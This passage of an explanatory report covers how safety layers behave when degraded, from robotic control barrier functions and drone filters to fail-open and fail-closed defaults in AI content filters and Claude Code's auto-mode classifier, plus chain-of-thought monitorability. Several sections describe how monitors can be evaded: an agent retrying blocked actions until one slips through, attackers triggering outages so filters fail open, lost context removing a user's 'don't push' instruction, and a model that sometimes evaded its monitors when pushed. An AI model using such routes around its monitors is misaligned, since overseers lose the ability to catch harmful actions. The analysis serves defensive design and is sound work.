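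*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) reports that robust filters fail in different ways. Filters that use the best estimate plus a safety term tend to allow collisions as the estimation error grows. Filters that look for one command that is safe in every possible state become too cautious when it is unclear which way to steer. The paper's method assumes the worst case for the system's natural motion but uses the best estimate for the effect of the command. A quick calculation afterwards can often confirm that the chosen command is safe in every possible state.

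They also trained a neural network to choose the safety term, which made the filter faster and less cautious. A four-legged robot with a drifting position estimate collided when it used a standard barrier function but got through the obstacles with the learned version. The learned version has no formal guarantee, so it doesn't replace the proof, but it is evidence that such filters can work.

van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, attack the problem of limited brakes directly. Their filter predicts where the backup controller would take the system from the current estimate and draws an envelope around that path to cover the estimation error. The whole envelope must stay safe and end in a small region where the backup can hold the system indefinitely. Inside the resulting set a feasible safe command always exists, because the backup's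 own command is one.

The assumptions are demanding because the error needs a known bound, including in the final region, and the model of the system has to be exact. The envelope also widens as the prediction extends further ahead. In the most general formula it grows exponentially, so with a hypothetical growth rate of 1 per second, an error of 10 centimetres becomes about 15 metres after 5 seconds. This affects a backup that finishes quickly, such as braking, much less than one that has to drive to the next exit.

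### Correcting the observations instead of the commands

The filters described so far change the command. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compared this with changing the information the main controller receives.

In the simulation, about 65 delivery drones at a time flew crossing and merging routes. Each drone followed a fixed route, and once a second a neural network made it slow down, hold its speed or speed up. The network had learned to do this by trial and error, using accurate satellite positions. Two drones less than 100 metres apart counted as a near-collision.

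The researchers then corrupted the positions by up to 60 metres along each axis and the speeds by up to 2 m/s. A simulated adversary chose the errors that best hid the danger. A degradation level between 0 and 1 set how much of the maximum error applied.

Both filters first took the reported positions and moved each pair of drones towards each other by the largest error the designers had assumed. The action filter then checked the three possible speed changes against a barrier constraint for this worst case and selected the acceptable one nearest to the network's choice. The observation filter instead gave the worst-case positions to the network, which selected the speed change.

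Correcting the observations worked very well. These are the near-collisions per episode, with an assumed error of 70% of the maximum:

| Degradation level | No filter | Corrected observations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (perfect sensing) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Zongo and Wei put the average reduction at 90%. The action filter made no measurable difference.

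The researchers think this happens because the barrier constraint covers only the next second, while the network had learned whole sequences of speed changes, so overriding one step can spoil the rest. At least one action almost always satisfied the constraint, so a shortage of acceptable actions wasn't the problem. When the researchers made the barrier much more sensitive to closing speed, the action filter did worse than no filter.

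This doesn't show that filtering commands is a bad idea in general, because the barrier was designed by hand, the network had never trained with it, and the filter could choose from only three speed changes. A car's filter can brake by any amount, and stopping for a lorry takes less planning than threading through traffic.

The results depended heavily on how much error the filter assumed. When it allowed for only 10% of the maximum error, near-collisions remained frequent at degradation levels of 0.25 and above. When it allowed for the maximum error, false alarms became a problem under good conditions.

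Even the best setting raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode when sensing was perfect. Each configuration ran for 100 episodes, so that is roughly 2 events against 8, and some of the difference could be chance, though chance could not explain the drop from 67 to 8 at full degradation. If the rise is real, leaving the filter on all the time is worthwhile only if position data is bad often enough. At degradation level 0.25, the filter prevents 0.17 near-collisions per episode, compared with the 0.06 it adds to a clean episode, so it breaks even when about a quarter of episodes are degraded. Degradation may well be that common over a city full of tall buildings, but over open country the filter should probably be off until something indicates a problem.

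### Why only one of the filters has a guarantee

The action filter did nothing useful in this experiment, but it has a formal guarantee that the observation filter lacks. It checks each command against an inequality before letting it through. As with the enforcers described earlier, the guarantee holds for any main controller. The observation filter doesn't constrain the command, so its safety depends on how the network responds to pessimistic positions, which can only be determined by testing.

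The guarantee holds only if the drones start in the safe set, the error stays within the assumed bound, and the one-second prediction is right. If the margin $h$ is already negative, the constraint requires only that it become less negative, for example from -1,000 to -800, so two drones can satisfy it and still come too close. Zongo and Wei think the guarantee may justify action filtering where a regulator demands proof. A designer could also combine action filtering with corrected observations for the network, using a barrier that steps in only when a collision is close, but Zongo and Wei did not test this.

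### What no filter can do with missing information

Better algorithms can't make up for every lack of information. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that applies to any safety layer that decides from observations.

Suppose a car in fog wants to continue at 21.5 m/s. Either the road is clear or a lorry has stopped 40 metres ahead. Continuing is safe in one case and not in the other. Then

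$$\bar{\alpha} + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

where $\bar{\alpha}$ is the chance that the layer permits something unsafe when the lorry is there, and $\beta$ is the chance that it refuses to let the car continue when the road is clear. The third quantity, $\delta$ (no relation to the slack variable), measures how well the observations distinguish the two cases. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if the car can always tell them apart.

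If the fog hides the lorry completely, $\delta$ is 0. A layer that lets the car continue on 99% of clear roads will also let it continue towards at least 99% of stopped lorries. With $\delta = 0.9$ and a tolerated risk of 1%, the layer must refuse to let the car continue on at least 9% of clear roads. Changing the threshold or adding computing power can't remove these limits, because the sensor data lacks the information needed to tell the two cases apart more reliably.

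Wan and colleagues describe three ways to stay safe anyway:

- Rule out the dangerous case in advance, for instance by running the vehicle on a fenced track where no lorry can stop.
- Permit only actions that are safe in both cases. For the car this means slowing down until it can stop within the range it can still trust.
- Hand over to a backup that engineers have verified separately, when no action is safe in both cases.

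In each of these, the car stays safe without finding out whether the lorry is there. The second is also a good general rule for tightening limits. The layer keeps a set of all the states the system might be in and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. As sensing gets worse, the set grows and the layer permits fewer actions. The risk stays the same as long as the true state is in the set.

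If engineers estimate 13 quantities separately, each with a 95% interval, and the errors are independent, all 13 true values lie in their intervals only about 51% of the time. A system that relies on all 13 needs joint intervals, which are wider.

Repeated attempts are another trap. Many planners propose an action, and if the safety layer rejects it, they propose another. If the layer wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 10 gets through is

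$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

With 50 proposals, the chance that at least one unsafe proposal is approved is 92%. This can happen even if the planner isn't designed to get around the safety layer, because planners normally retry after a rejection. The safety layer can prevent this by calculating the permitted set once, from all the states the system could be in, and checking every proposal against that set. A car with a limit of 10.6 m/s can then reject a request for 15 m/s fifty times without any increase in risk.

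### Backups that work with eyes closed

A backup is useful only if it works without the failed sensor. *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* (Laine, Chiu and Tomlin, 2020) shows how a vehicle can always keep such a backup. The vehicle must stay within the eyes-closed safety kernel, which is the set of states from which it could still avoid a collision if it lost sight of an obstacle now and never saw it again.

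The calculation first finds everywhere the obstacle could go from its last known position, given its top speed and how sharply it can turn. It then finds the vehicle states from which some manoeuvre avoids that whole region as it grows. The method treats the obstacle as if it were trying to cause a collision, which is pessimistic for pedestrians but makes the result hold for any movement within the assumed limits. The vehicle still has to measure its own position and speed, which it can do for a few seconds with wheel and inertial sensors.

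This improves on the simple stopping rule because it uses what the car saw before the failure. The car that has just seen 60 metres of empty road at 21.5 m/s needs 4.6 seconds to stop, and a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers about 7 metres in that time. If nobody was within 7 metres of its path, and nothing beyond the 60 metres was coming towards it, the car can lose its cameras and still stop safely, but it can't do so on a street with people on the pavement. At 10.6 m/s it stops in 2.8 seconds, and the same pedestrian covers about 4 metres. The right speed therefore depends on how close people are to the car's path as well as on how far the car can see.

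In the paper's example, a car with a top speed of 4 units has to avoid one with a top speed of 3. The faster car can escape unless the two start out overlapping, or it starts out heading towards the other car and can't turn away in time.

The computer does most of the calculation in advance and then looks up the answer in milliseconds. The amount of advance calculation grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the two vehicles, so Laine and colleagues used very simple models. Handling a street with twenty moving people would require approximations.

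The biggest assumption is that the vehicle notices the loss instantly. Laine and colleagues leave detection to other methods. If a frozen image goes unnoticed for two seconds, a car at 21.5 m/s travels 43 metres on a plan based on old information. Designers can instead project the obstacle's possible movement from the last reading they are confident about, which may be older than the last reading received. This makes the kernel smaller and the car slower, but it lets them include the detection delay in their calculations.

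### Switching down and back

Suppose the car has a speed limit of 16.7 m/s when its trusted range is at least 40 metres and 10.6 m/s when the range is shorter. In patchy fog the range varies between 38 and 42 metres, so with a single threshold the car would keep braking and accelerating, which is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous for the driver behind.

Hysteresis uses two thresholds to keep the limit from switching back and forth when the estimated sensing range hovers near a single threshold. A car might lower its speed limit as soon as the range falls below 40 metres but raise it again only above 50. The gap should be larger than the normal fluctuation in the estimate. The car should lower the limit immediately and raise it slowly, because a late reduction can cause a crash, while a late increase adds a few seconds to the trip.

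Larger swings need a minimum waiting time as well. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) calls this the dwell time, and requires the system to settle under the backup controller before the main controller returns. The wait improves comfort, and it also helps prevent instability, since switching too often between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable on its own. Filters that make continuous corrections have a related problem with rapid switching, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives this "chattering" as one reason to prefer a Simplex design when computing power is limited.

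The strictest option is latching, where the backup controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that traditional Simplex designs work this way and that there was relatively little research on giving control back. The paper adds a rule for switching back and retrains the main controller after it proposes something unsafe. The test cases include a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. A rover can probably finish a short trip on its backup, but a patient would have to live with the poorer control for much longer.

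Before the main controller gets full authority back, at least these conditions should hold:

- The readings have passed an independent check for a set time. Looking normal isn't enough, as GPS receivers after spoofing show.
- The system is in a state that is safe under the full-authority rules, including the reserve for another sudden loss. Laine and colleagues similarly let normal control resume when observations return, provided the vehicle stays in the eyes-closed kernel.
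- The backup still works, so that it can take over again.
- The main controller has updated its plan. Otherwise its first command may be based on the situation before the failure.

A short period without dropouts is weaker evidence than it seems. If dropouts happen at random, a minute without one is still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an average of one every 20 seconds. Waiting several minutes helps, but the reserve is more useful because it keeps the car safe even if a dropout comes right after the switch.

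How strict the rule for returning should be depends on the cause. For an automated car, a reasonable set might be:

| Cause | Tighten | Restore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fog, glare or rain | Immediately, in line with the trusted range | Gradually, once the range has stayed above the upper threshold |
| Brief dropouts of one sensor | At the first dropout | After a clean period, but latch after the third dropout in a trip |
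| Sensors disagree and nobody knows why | Immediately | After someone has found the cause |
| The backup loses a sensor it needs | Immediately, and stop while the main system still can | After a repair |

A limit should latch (stay in place until it is reset) after an unexplained disagreement between readings, since they may agree again while the fault is still there. A limit set for fog shouldn't latch, because fog clears by itself and the car can measure that it has. Latching can leave people with more work, as it did for the Boeing 787 crew who had to fly by hand to Singapore. When the added work is substantial, designers should look for a partial restoration that is safe even if the fault returns.

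Restoring the limit gradually helps with this. When the range goes from 20 back to 60 metres, the car could raise its limit by 1 m/s every second, reaching the limit for 60 metres in about 11 seconds. If the fog closes in again after 3 seconds, the car is travelling at 13.6 m/s and only has to slow by 3 m/s, which takes half a second of full braking once the brakes are on.

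## What should AI monitors and filters do when they cannot judge?

A car that loses part of its sensing range can slow down, but a classifier that checks an AI agent's commands can only allow each command, block it or ask a person. It has to do one of these even when it has no verdict, for example because its server is down or the conversation is too long for it to read. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have each chosen a different default for these cases.

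### Three defaults

| | Microsoft's content filter | OpenAI's Guardrails | Claude Code's auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it checks | Prompts and replies | Inputs and outputs of a developer's application | An agent's actions on a computer |
| Default without a verdict | Delivers the reply unfiltered | Carries on | Blocks the action |
| What the calling software gets | An error inside an otherwise normal response | The same value as for "no violation" | A denial that mentions the failed check |

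Microsoft's filter runs text through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering". The response carries the usual success code, and the only sign of trouble is an error object in a field for filter results. The filter therefore fails open, and developers find out only if their code checks for that object, as Microsoft advises. Another version of the documentation spells the field's name without the final "s". Code that looks for the wrong name would find no error and treat the reply as filtered.

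Guardrails is a software library that adds checks to applications built on language models, for example to detect personal data. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls the library's default behavior "fail-safe". If a check can't run, the application continues, and the library returns "False" for whether the check found a violation, just as it does for a clean input. OpenAI gives an invalid model name as an example of a cause. A typo in that name would therefore disable the check from the first day, and every result would look clean. Developers can switch on a strict mode, "fail-secure", which raises an exception instead.

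The failure may still be detectable. Mend's *Error handling* describes a similar library that also counts a failed check as no violation but sets a separate flag. An application can use the flag to distinguish a failed check from one that found no violation, if its developer knows to look for it.

In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model acts as a classifier and reviews shell commands, network requests and other risky actions before they run. According to Anthropic, Claude Code blocks the action if the classifier is unavailable or returns something unreadable. In sessions where Anthropic's server does the checking, the agent's turn ends after ten responses in a row without a verdict. If the conversation is too long for Claude Code's own classifier and the software can't shorten it, Claude Code asks the user about the action in interactive sessions.

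Auto mode fails open in one case. When an agent delegates work to a subagent, the classifier reviews that work before the main agent reads the subagent's report. If the classifier is down at that point, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work. This seems reasonable, since the subagent's actions were already checked as they happened.

### Going back to human approval

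If auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this rule as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. In an automated run there is nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work.

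Random false blocks should rarely trigger this rule. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, so 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 such actions. But false blocks tend to come in clusters. A classifier without information about a company's internal servers may block every upload to them, and Anthropic thinks repeated blocks usually have this kind of cause.

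The rule is weaker against a persistent agent. Anthropic also collected 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. As with a planner that keeps proposing unsafe actions, each retry gives the agent another chance to get through. If the misses were independent, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. The rate would be lower if the classifier judges similar attempts similarly.

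### Is the person a stronger check?

Users approve almost everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%, compared with 93% in the earlier post. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so this proves little by itself. The better evidence comes from a study with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission prompt per session displayed a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered.) The published totals imply this breakdown:

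| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, testers caught only 6, or about 5%. If their errors had been independent, testers would have caught about 16. The commands the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people too, which makes a person a poor second check on a working classifier.

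When the classifier is down, the relevant figure is the 13.6%. That is better than no check at all, but far worse than blocking.

Testers also got worse with repetition. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode could help, since its users get few prompts and each one should stand out more. Users seem to pay attention when a question warrants it, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. But someone who gets a prompt after three blocks in a row may conclude that the classifier is too strict and click "approve" just to continue.

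Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm, and 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the work they were doing. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often ordinary sessions go wrong.

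Anthropic is assessing its own product here, mostly in the post that announces it as the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. The 17% miss rate is less flattering, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that worked with Anthropic, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

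Even a large bias would be hard-pressed to explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%. But the gap applies to people clicking through routine prompts, and Anthropic itself writes that auto mode is no "drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes infrastructure. A person is probably a strong fallback only when they have a few important decisions to make, with enough time and information to make them.

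### When blocking is worth it

Suppose the classifier gives no verdict on an action. Let $q$ be the chance that the action is harmful, $H$ the cost of the harm, and $C$ the cost of blocking a good action. Letting the action run costs $qH$ on average. Blocking it costs $(1-q)C$, because nothing is lost when the action was harmful. So the layer should block if

$$qH > (1-q)C$$

If an agent's actions are harmful 1 time in 1,000 and a needless block wastes 10 dollars of an engineer's time, the expected cost of blocking an action is 9.99 dollars. If the action edits a file and the worst outcome is 200 dollars of repair work, the expected cost of allowing it is 20 cents, so it should go ahead. If the action could destroy a production database worth a million dollars, the expected cost of allowing it is 1,000 dollars, so it should wait. The two costs are equal when the possible harm is about 10,000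 dollars.

This partly justifies the different defaults. A writing assistant with a million users loses a lot if every reply stops, and one unfiltered reply usually does little harm. Letting unfiltered replies through would be hard to defend in a counselling app for teenagers. Microsoft can't know which of these a customer is building, so the customer should decide deliberately what happens when the error object appears.

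Asking a person is the third option. If a review costs $R$ and the reviewer catches a fraction $h$ of harmful actions, the average cost is roughly

$$R + q(1-h)H$$

plus the cost of any good actions the reviewer refuses. For the database, with a 2-dollar review and the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, this is 866 dollars. Blocking costs 10. The reviewer would have to catch more than 99% of harmful actions to do better than a block.

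However, $C$ grows as the outage goes on. A 30-second block costs almost nothing, but an afternoon without a deployment might cost 2,000 dollars. Blocking then costs more than letting the action run, and the best choice is a careful review. If an engineer spends an hour on it, at 100 dollars, and catches 95% of harmful actions, the average cost is only 150 dollars. So for a dangerous action, it makes sense to block first and bring in a reviewer if the check stays down.

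### Outages that someone causes

The calculation so far assumed that unchecked actions are no more harmful than any others. That holds if checks fail at random. Let $q_0$ be the ordinary share of harmful actions, $f_h$ the chance that the check fails on a harmful action, and $f_g$ the chance that it fails on a good one. Among the actions without a verdict, the harmful share is

$$q = \frac{q_0 f_h}{q_0 f_h + (1-q_0) f_g}$$

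If both failure rates are 1 in 1,000, $q$ stays at 1 in 1,000. But if an attacker can make the check fail on half of the harmful actions, a filter that fails open will let those actions through, and $q$ rises to about 1 in 3. Blocking then becomes worthwhile when the possible harm is about 20 dollars, down from about 10,000, so even the 200-dollar file edit should wait.

Attackers who can't cause an outage may still be able to exploit one by saving their requests for it. If this makes harmful requests ten times as common during the outage, $q$ rises to about 1% and the threshold drops to about 1,000 dollars.

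Content can also cause a failure without anyone intending it. In Claude Code, a separate safety check sometimes blocks the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. Claude Code then sends the agent a message correctly stating that this isn't a judgment about the action. But a conversation that triggers a safety check is probably riskier than average, whereas a server outage that affects every customer isn't evidence about the risk of any one request. The safety layer should therefore record why it has no verdict, and be stricter when the failure is specific to one request.

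### Reversible and irreversible actions

The harm $H$ varies far more between actions than $C$ does, so a single default will be wrong much of the time. It makes more sense to base the default on whether someone can undo the action.

| Action without a verdict | Default | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read a project file | Allow | It changes nothing, though it may bring secrets into the conversation |
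| Edit a file under version control | Allow, up to a limit | Someone can review and undo it |
| Delete files that have no backup | Block | Nobody can restore them |
| Send data outside the company | Block | Nobody can take it back |
| Deploy to production | Block, then a careful review | It affects users before anyone can undo it |

Claude Code already works broadly like this. It can read files and edit most files inside the project without the classifier, partly because developers can review the edits through version control. If the classifier is down, Anthropic suggests continuing with read-only tasks and returning to the blocked action later. The agent can therefore still do some useful work, like a car in limp-home mode.

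An action is only reversible if someone notices the problem in time. An edit to a deployment script is easy to undo until the script next runs, and an agent that misunderstands its task can repeat one mistake in hundreds of files overnight. This is why the table limits unchecked edits. After, say, 50 of them, the agent should stop, and the classifier should check those edits once it is working again, before anyone merges them.

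Once the outage ends, the recovered classifier should check the blocked actions first, so that a person reviews only the difficult cases. Waymo's remote workers couldn't keep up when a power cut caused a spike in requests, and a developer who finds 60 approvals waiting will probably approve them without checking each one.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

A safety check that fails can take down everything behind it. Cloudflare carries web traffic for many sites and filters out attacks. One of its products uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and website owners can block visitors with bad scores. The model needs a file listing the traits, or features, it should use. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

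On 18 November, a change to database permissions caused the query behind the file to return duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The software normally used about 60 features and had room for 200, but the new file exceeded that limit.

Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy, the software that passes on web requests. On the new version, the bot detector crashed and visitors got error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marks the request as coming from a bot. Sites that blocked bots therefore turned away many real people, while sites that didn't use the score were unaffected.

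Both versions failed closed by accident, because the engineers had assumed that the file would always be valid. The old version's behaviour is arguably the worse design, because zero was also a legitimate score, so a site could not distinguish "certainly a bot" from "no score". Guardrails has the same weakness in the opposite direction when it returns "False" for a check that never ran. A filter needs a separate value for "no verdict", and every program that uses its output needs a rule for that value.

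The fault was hard to diagnose because the network kept recovering and failing. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also happened to go down, and the team suspected an attack. Errors began at 11:28, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

Some checks also locked out people who needed to respond. Customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard because the login page used a bot check that was also down. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its own security systems kept engineers from tools they needed. Designers should include such lockouts when they estimate the harm from blocking, and provide an emergency route that doesn't depend on the failed check. Cloudflare has since built backup routes for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised the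 emergency procedures in April 2026.

Cloudflare also changed its systems to keep using the last good version of a file when a new one is bad, an approach it calls "fail stale". If no good version exists, each product fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none, and the bot detector now fails open.

Keeping the last good version of a bot filter's feature list is often better than letting all traffic through or blocking it all, because a list from an hour ago should still catch most bots. The list becomes less effective as bots change their tactics, so it needs an expiry time. Letting traffic through after that is sensible for most websites, because one more bot does much less damage than turning everyone away. Operators who rely on bot scores to stop password guessing would probably prefer to block traffic.

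If Anthropic's server doesn't review a session, Claude Code sends the actions to its own classifier as a backup. If a provider doesn't offer the usual classifier model, or a company's policy excludes it, Claude Code usually substitutes the model running the session. That keeps the check working, but the agent and its monitor then have the same blind spots.

### When the filter gets worse without an error

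A filter can also keep returning verdicts while detecting less. Unfamiliar input is the most obvious cause. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters in eight languages and warns that quality "might vary" in others. If a customer's users started writing in Swahili, the filter would return the same kind of response, with no error, but might provide much less protection. Out-of-distribution detection could flag the change but would not measure how much the filter still catches.

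A monitor may also be unable to judge because context is missing. If a Claude Code user writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block any attempt to push code to a shared repository. But it rereads the instruction from the conversation at every check. When a conversation gets long, the software replaces older messages with a summary, and the instruction can disappear. The classifier then permits the push with no sign that anything is missing, whereas a conversation too long to check produces an error. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything the user needs to guarantee, since the software stores such rules outside the conversation.

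A supplier can also change the filter itself. On Microsoft's support forum, a developer called jaehyung1.lee asked why the filter had started giving lower severity ratings to content it used to block. The developer couldn't tell whether the filter had become more accurate or less sensitive, or had a temporary fault.

### Reasoning that no longer explains the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can check this text for signs of a harmful plan. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

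The method depends on the model's written reasoning reflecting how it reached its answer. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for the degree to which a monitor can rely on that reasoning. If monitorability falls, the monitor still receives fluent reasoning and returns verdicts, so the failure is hard to see from the outside, as with a frozen vane that still gives a plausible angle.

Measurements from 2025 were fairly encouraging. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored high. The test covers ordinary behaviour, and the researchers say it can't replace tests with models that try to evade the monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) found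 that monitoring works on current models, but the researchers warned that new training methods or larger models might weaken it.

By September 2026, monitorability had clearly declined from one OpenAI model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling the decrease "substantial". The model sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI pushed it to do so.

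OpenAI also found that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Fewer flags can mean that the model misbehaves less or that the monitor catches less, and a developer can't tell which from the flag count alone. OpenAI's other tests point to better behaviour, so less misbehaviour probably explains at least part of the drop.

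Monitorability also varies with the task. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark in which it was lower when a planted hint mainly affected the final answer, and higher when added information shaped the steps leading to that answer. The decline may be partly reversible, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training can raise monitorability scores, though by different amounts on different benchmarks. A higher score would be less reassuring if the model had only learned to write text that scores well on the test.

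Developers should therefore measure monitorability again for every new model, and trust the monitor less when monitorability falls. They also need a check that doesn't read the reasoning, such as Claude Code's classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. A drop in monitorability doesn't directly affect this classifier, but the classifier can miss a harmful plan made of innocent-looking steps.

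### Twenty known-bad inputs

An operator can detect silent decline in a filter by regularly sending it inputs it should block and counting how many it catches. Suppose the filter normally catches 95% of harmful inputs and each test uses 20. It should catch 19 on average, and the operator raises an alarm if it catches 15 or fewer.

| True detection rate | Average caught | Chance of an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
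| 95% | 19 | 0.3% |
| 85% | 17 | 17% |
| 70% | 14 | 76% |
| 50% | 10 | 99.4% |

One round of 20 test inputs is almost certain to reveal a fall in the filter's catch rate from 95% to 50%. With hourly tests, a healthy filter would set off a false alarm about every 16 days, and a second round with fresh inputs would usually show whether the alarm was false. A fall to 85% is much harder to detect and would need about 200 inputs per round. An alarm set to go off at 20 or more misses would then detect the fall about 98% of the time, with roughly the same rate of false alarms.

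The operator should send known-good inputs too. On the day of the outage, Cloudflare's old proxy would have passed a test that used only known bots, because it gave every request a bot's score. Twenty ordinary requests would have exposed the fault. Even two blocks out of 20 would be surprising for a filter that normally blocks 0.4% of good inputs, since the chance of that is about 0.3%.

The test inputs have to travel the same route as real traffic, because a filter can work when an engineer calls it directly and still be missing from the route the agent uses. They should cover every language and type of task that matters. They need to be replaced regularly, or the supplier may end up tuning the filter to them. The commands in them must never run, whatever the filter outputs.

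After a poor result, the filter can stay on with a lower limit on how much harm the actions it approves could do. In the earlier example, 1 action in 1,000 was harmful and a needless block cost 10 dollars. A filter that catches 95% of harmful actions leaves about 1 in 20,000 among those it approves, so its approval is good enough for actions that could do up to about 200,000 dollars of harm, which already excludes the million-dollar database. At 50% detection, the limit falls to about 20,000 dollars. The agent can keep working below the new limit, and anything above it should wait for a careful reviewer or a repaired filter.

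## How should a safety layer announce that it is degraded?

In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) argues that the problem in such accidents is a lack of feedback rather than too much automation. If the first officer had been flying by hand, he would probably have remarked that he had to keep correcting more, and the crew would have looked for the cause.

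Silent compensation takes away time the operator could have used to investigate. It also makes the handover worse, because the correction disappears when the autopilot disconnects. On AirAsia 8501, which crashed in 2014, a rudder fault and the crew's response to it disconnected the autopilot and put the aircraft into a degraded control mode. According to *Flying by Feeling* (Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021), the pilots took nine seconds to make a correcting input, and by then the aircraft had banked to 54 degrees.

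A safety layer with spare sensors may reject the first bad one and carry on with the others without notifying the operator. The operator then learns of that failure only when another sensor fails and the protection is lost. The layer should therefore report the first failure, even if nobody has to act on it yet.

When the compensation grows steadily, the system can also estimate how long it will last:

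$$t_{\text{left}} = \frac{u_{\max} - u}{r}$$

Here $u$ is the correction in use, $u_{\max}$ the largest one available and $r$ the rate of growth. If an autopilot can turn the control wheel by 20 degrees, is already using 12 and needs another half a degree every minute, it will reach its limit in about 16 minutes. An alert given only at the limit would leave the crew none of that time. The estimate assumes steady growth, but even a rough figure lets the crew judge whether they have time for a checklist.

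The information needed to notice a problem is often already in the cockpit. Norman quotes a 1987 incident report in which an autopilot masked a fuel leak by turning the control wheel to balance the aircraft. The wheel was in front of both pilots, but they noticed its position only after the flight engineer pointed out a strange fuel reading. Norman later took part in an informal simulator replay, where the flight engineer also missed the wheel's position, although he had read the report.

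Norman thinks designers leave out feedback because the automation works without it. He also admits that nobody knew how to provide it well. A programmer could easily write a check for an unusual wheel position, but the next problem would involve some other system, and constant comments from a machine that reported everything would annoy its operators.

A second difficulty is that operators may lack mode awareness, the knowledge of what the automation is doing and will do next. Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how pilots work with the flight management computer. *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, a later review by Sarter, lists poor feedback and inadequate mental models among the main causes of mode errors. A better alert improves the feedback. But unless it spells out the consequences, it does much less for a pilot who hears the name of a mode and doesn't know what it implies,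 as probably happened on Air France 447.

### What the alert should contain

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) quotes the US rule that airliner alerts must let the crew identify the abnormal condition and determine what to do about it. An operator whose safety layer has degraded also needs to know what still works and how much time is left.

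When a car that can drive itself on motorways displays "Driver assistance limited", the driver can't tell whether the car is still steering or whether they need to do anything. A more useful message would be: "Take the wheel now. The front camera is blocked. The backup can steer for ten seconds, then the car will stop."

The message states the action first because the driver may take in only the beginning. Speaking the whole message at an ordinary rate of about 150 words a minute would take more than eight of the ten seconds. The car should therefore speak only the first sentence, which takes less than two seconds, and show the rest on the display with a countdown.

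The message should name a cause only if the system has good evidence for it. The crew of Lufthansa 1829 received a fault message about the one vane that was working. "Sensors disagree, cause unknown" would have been less satisfying but more accurate.

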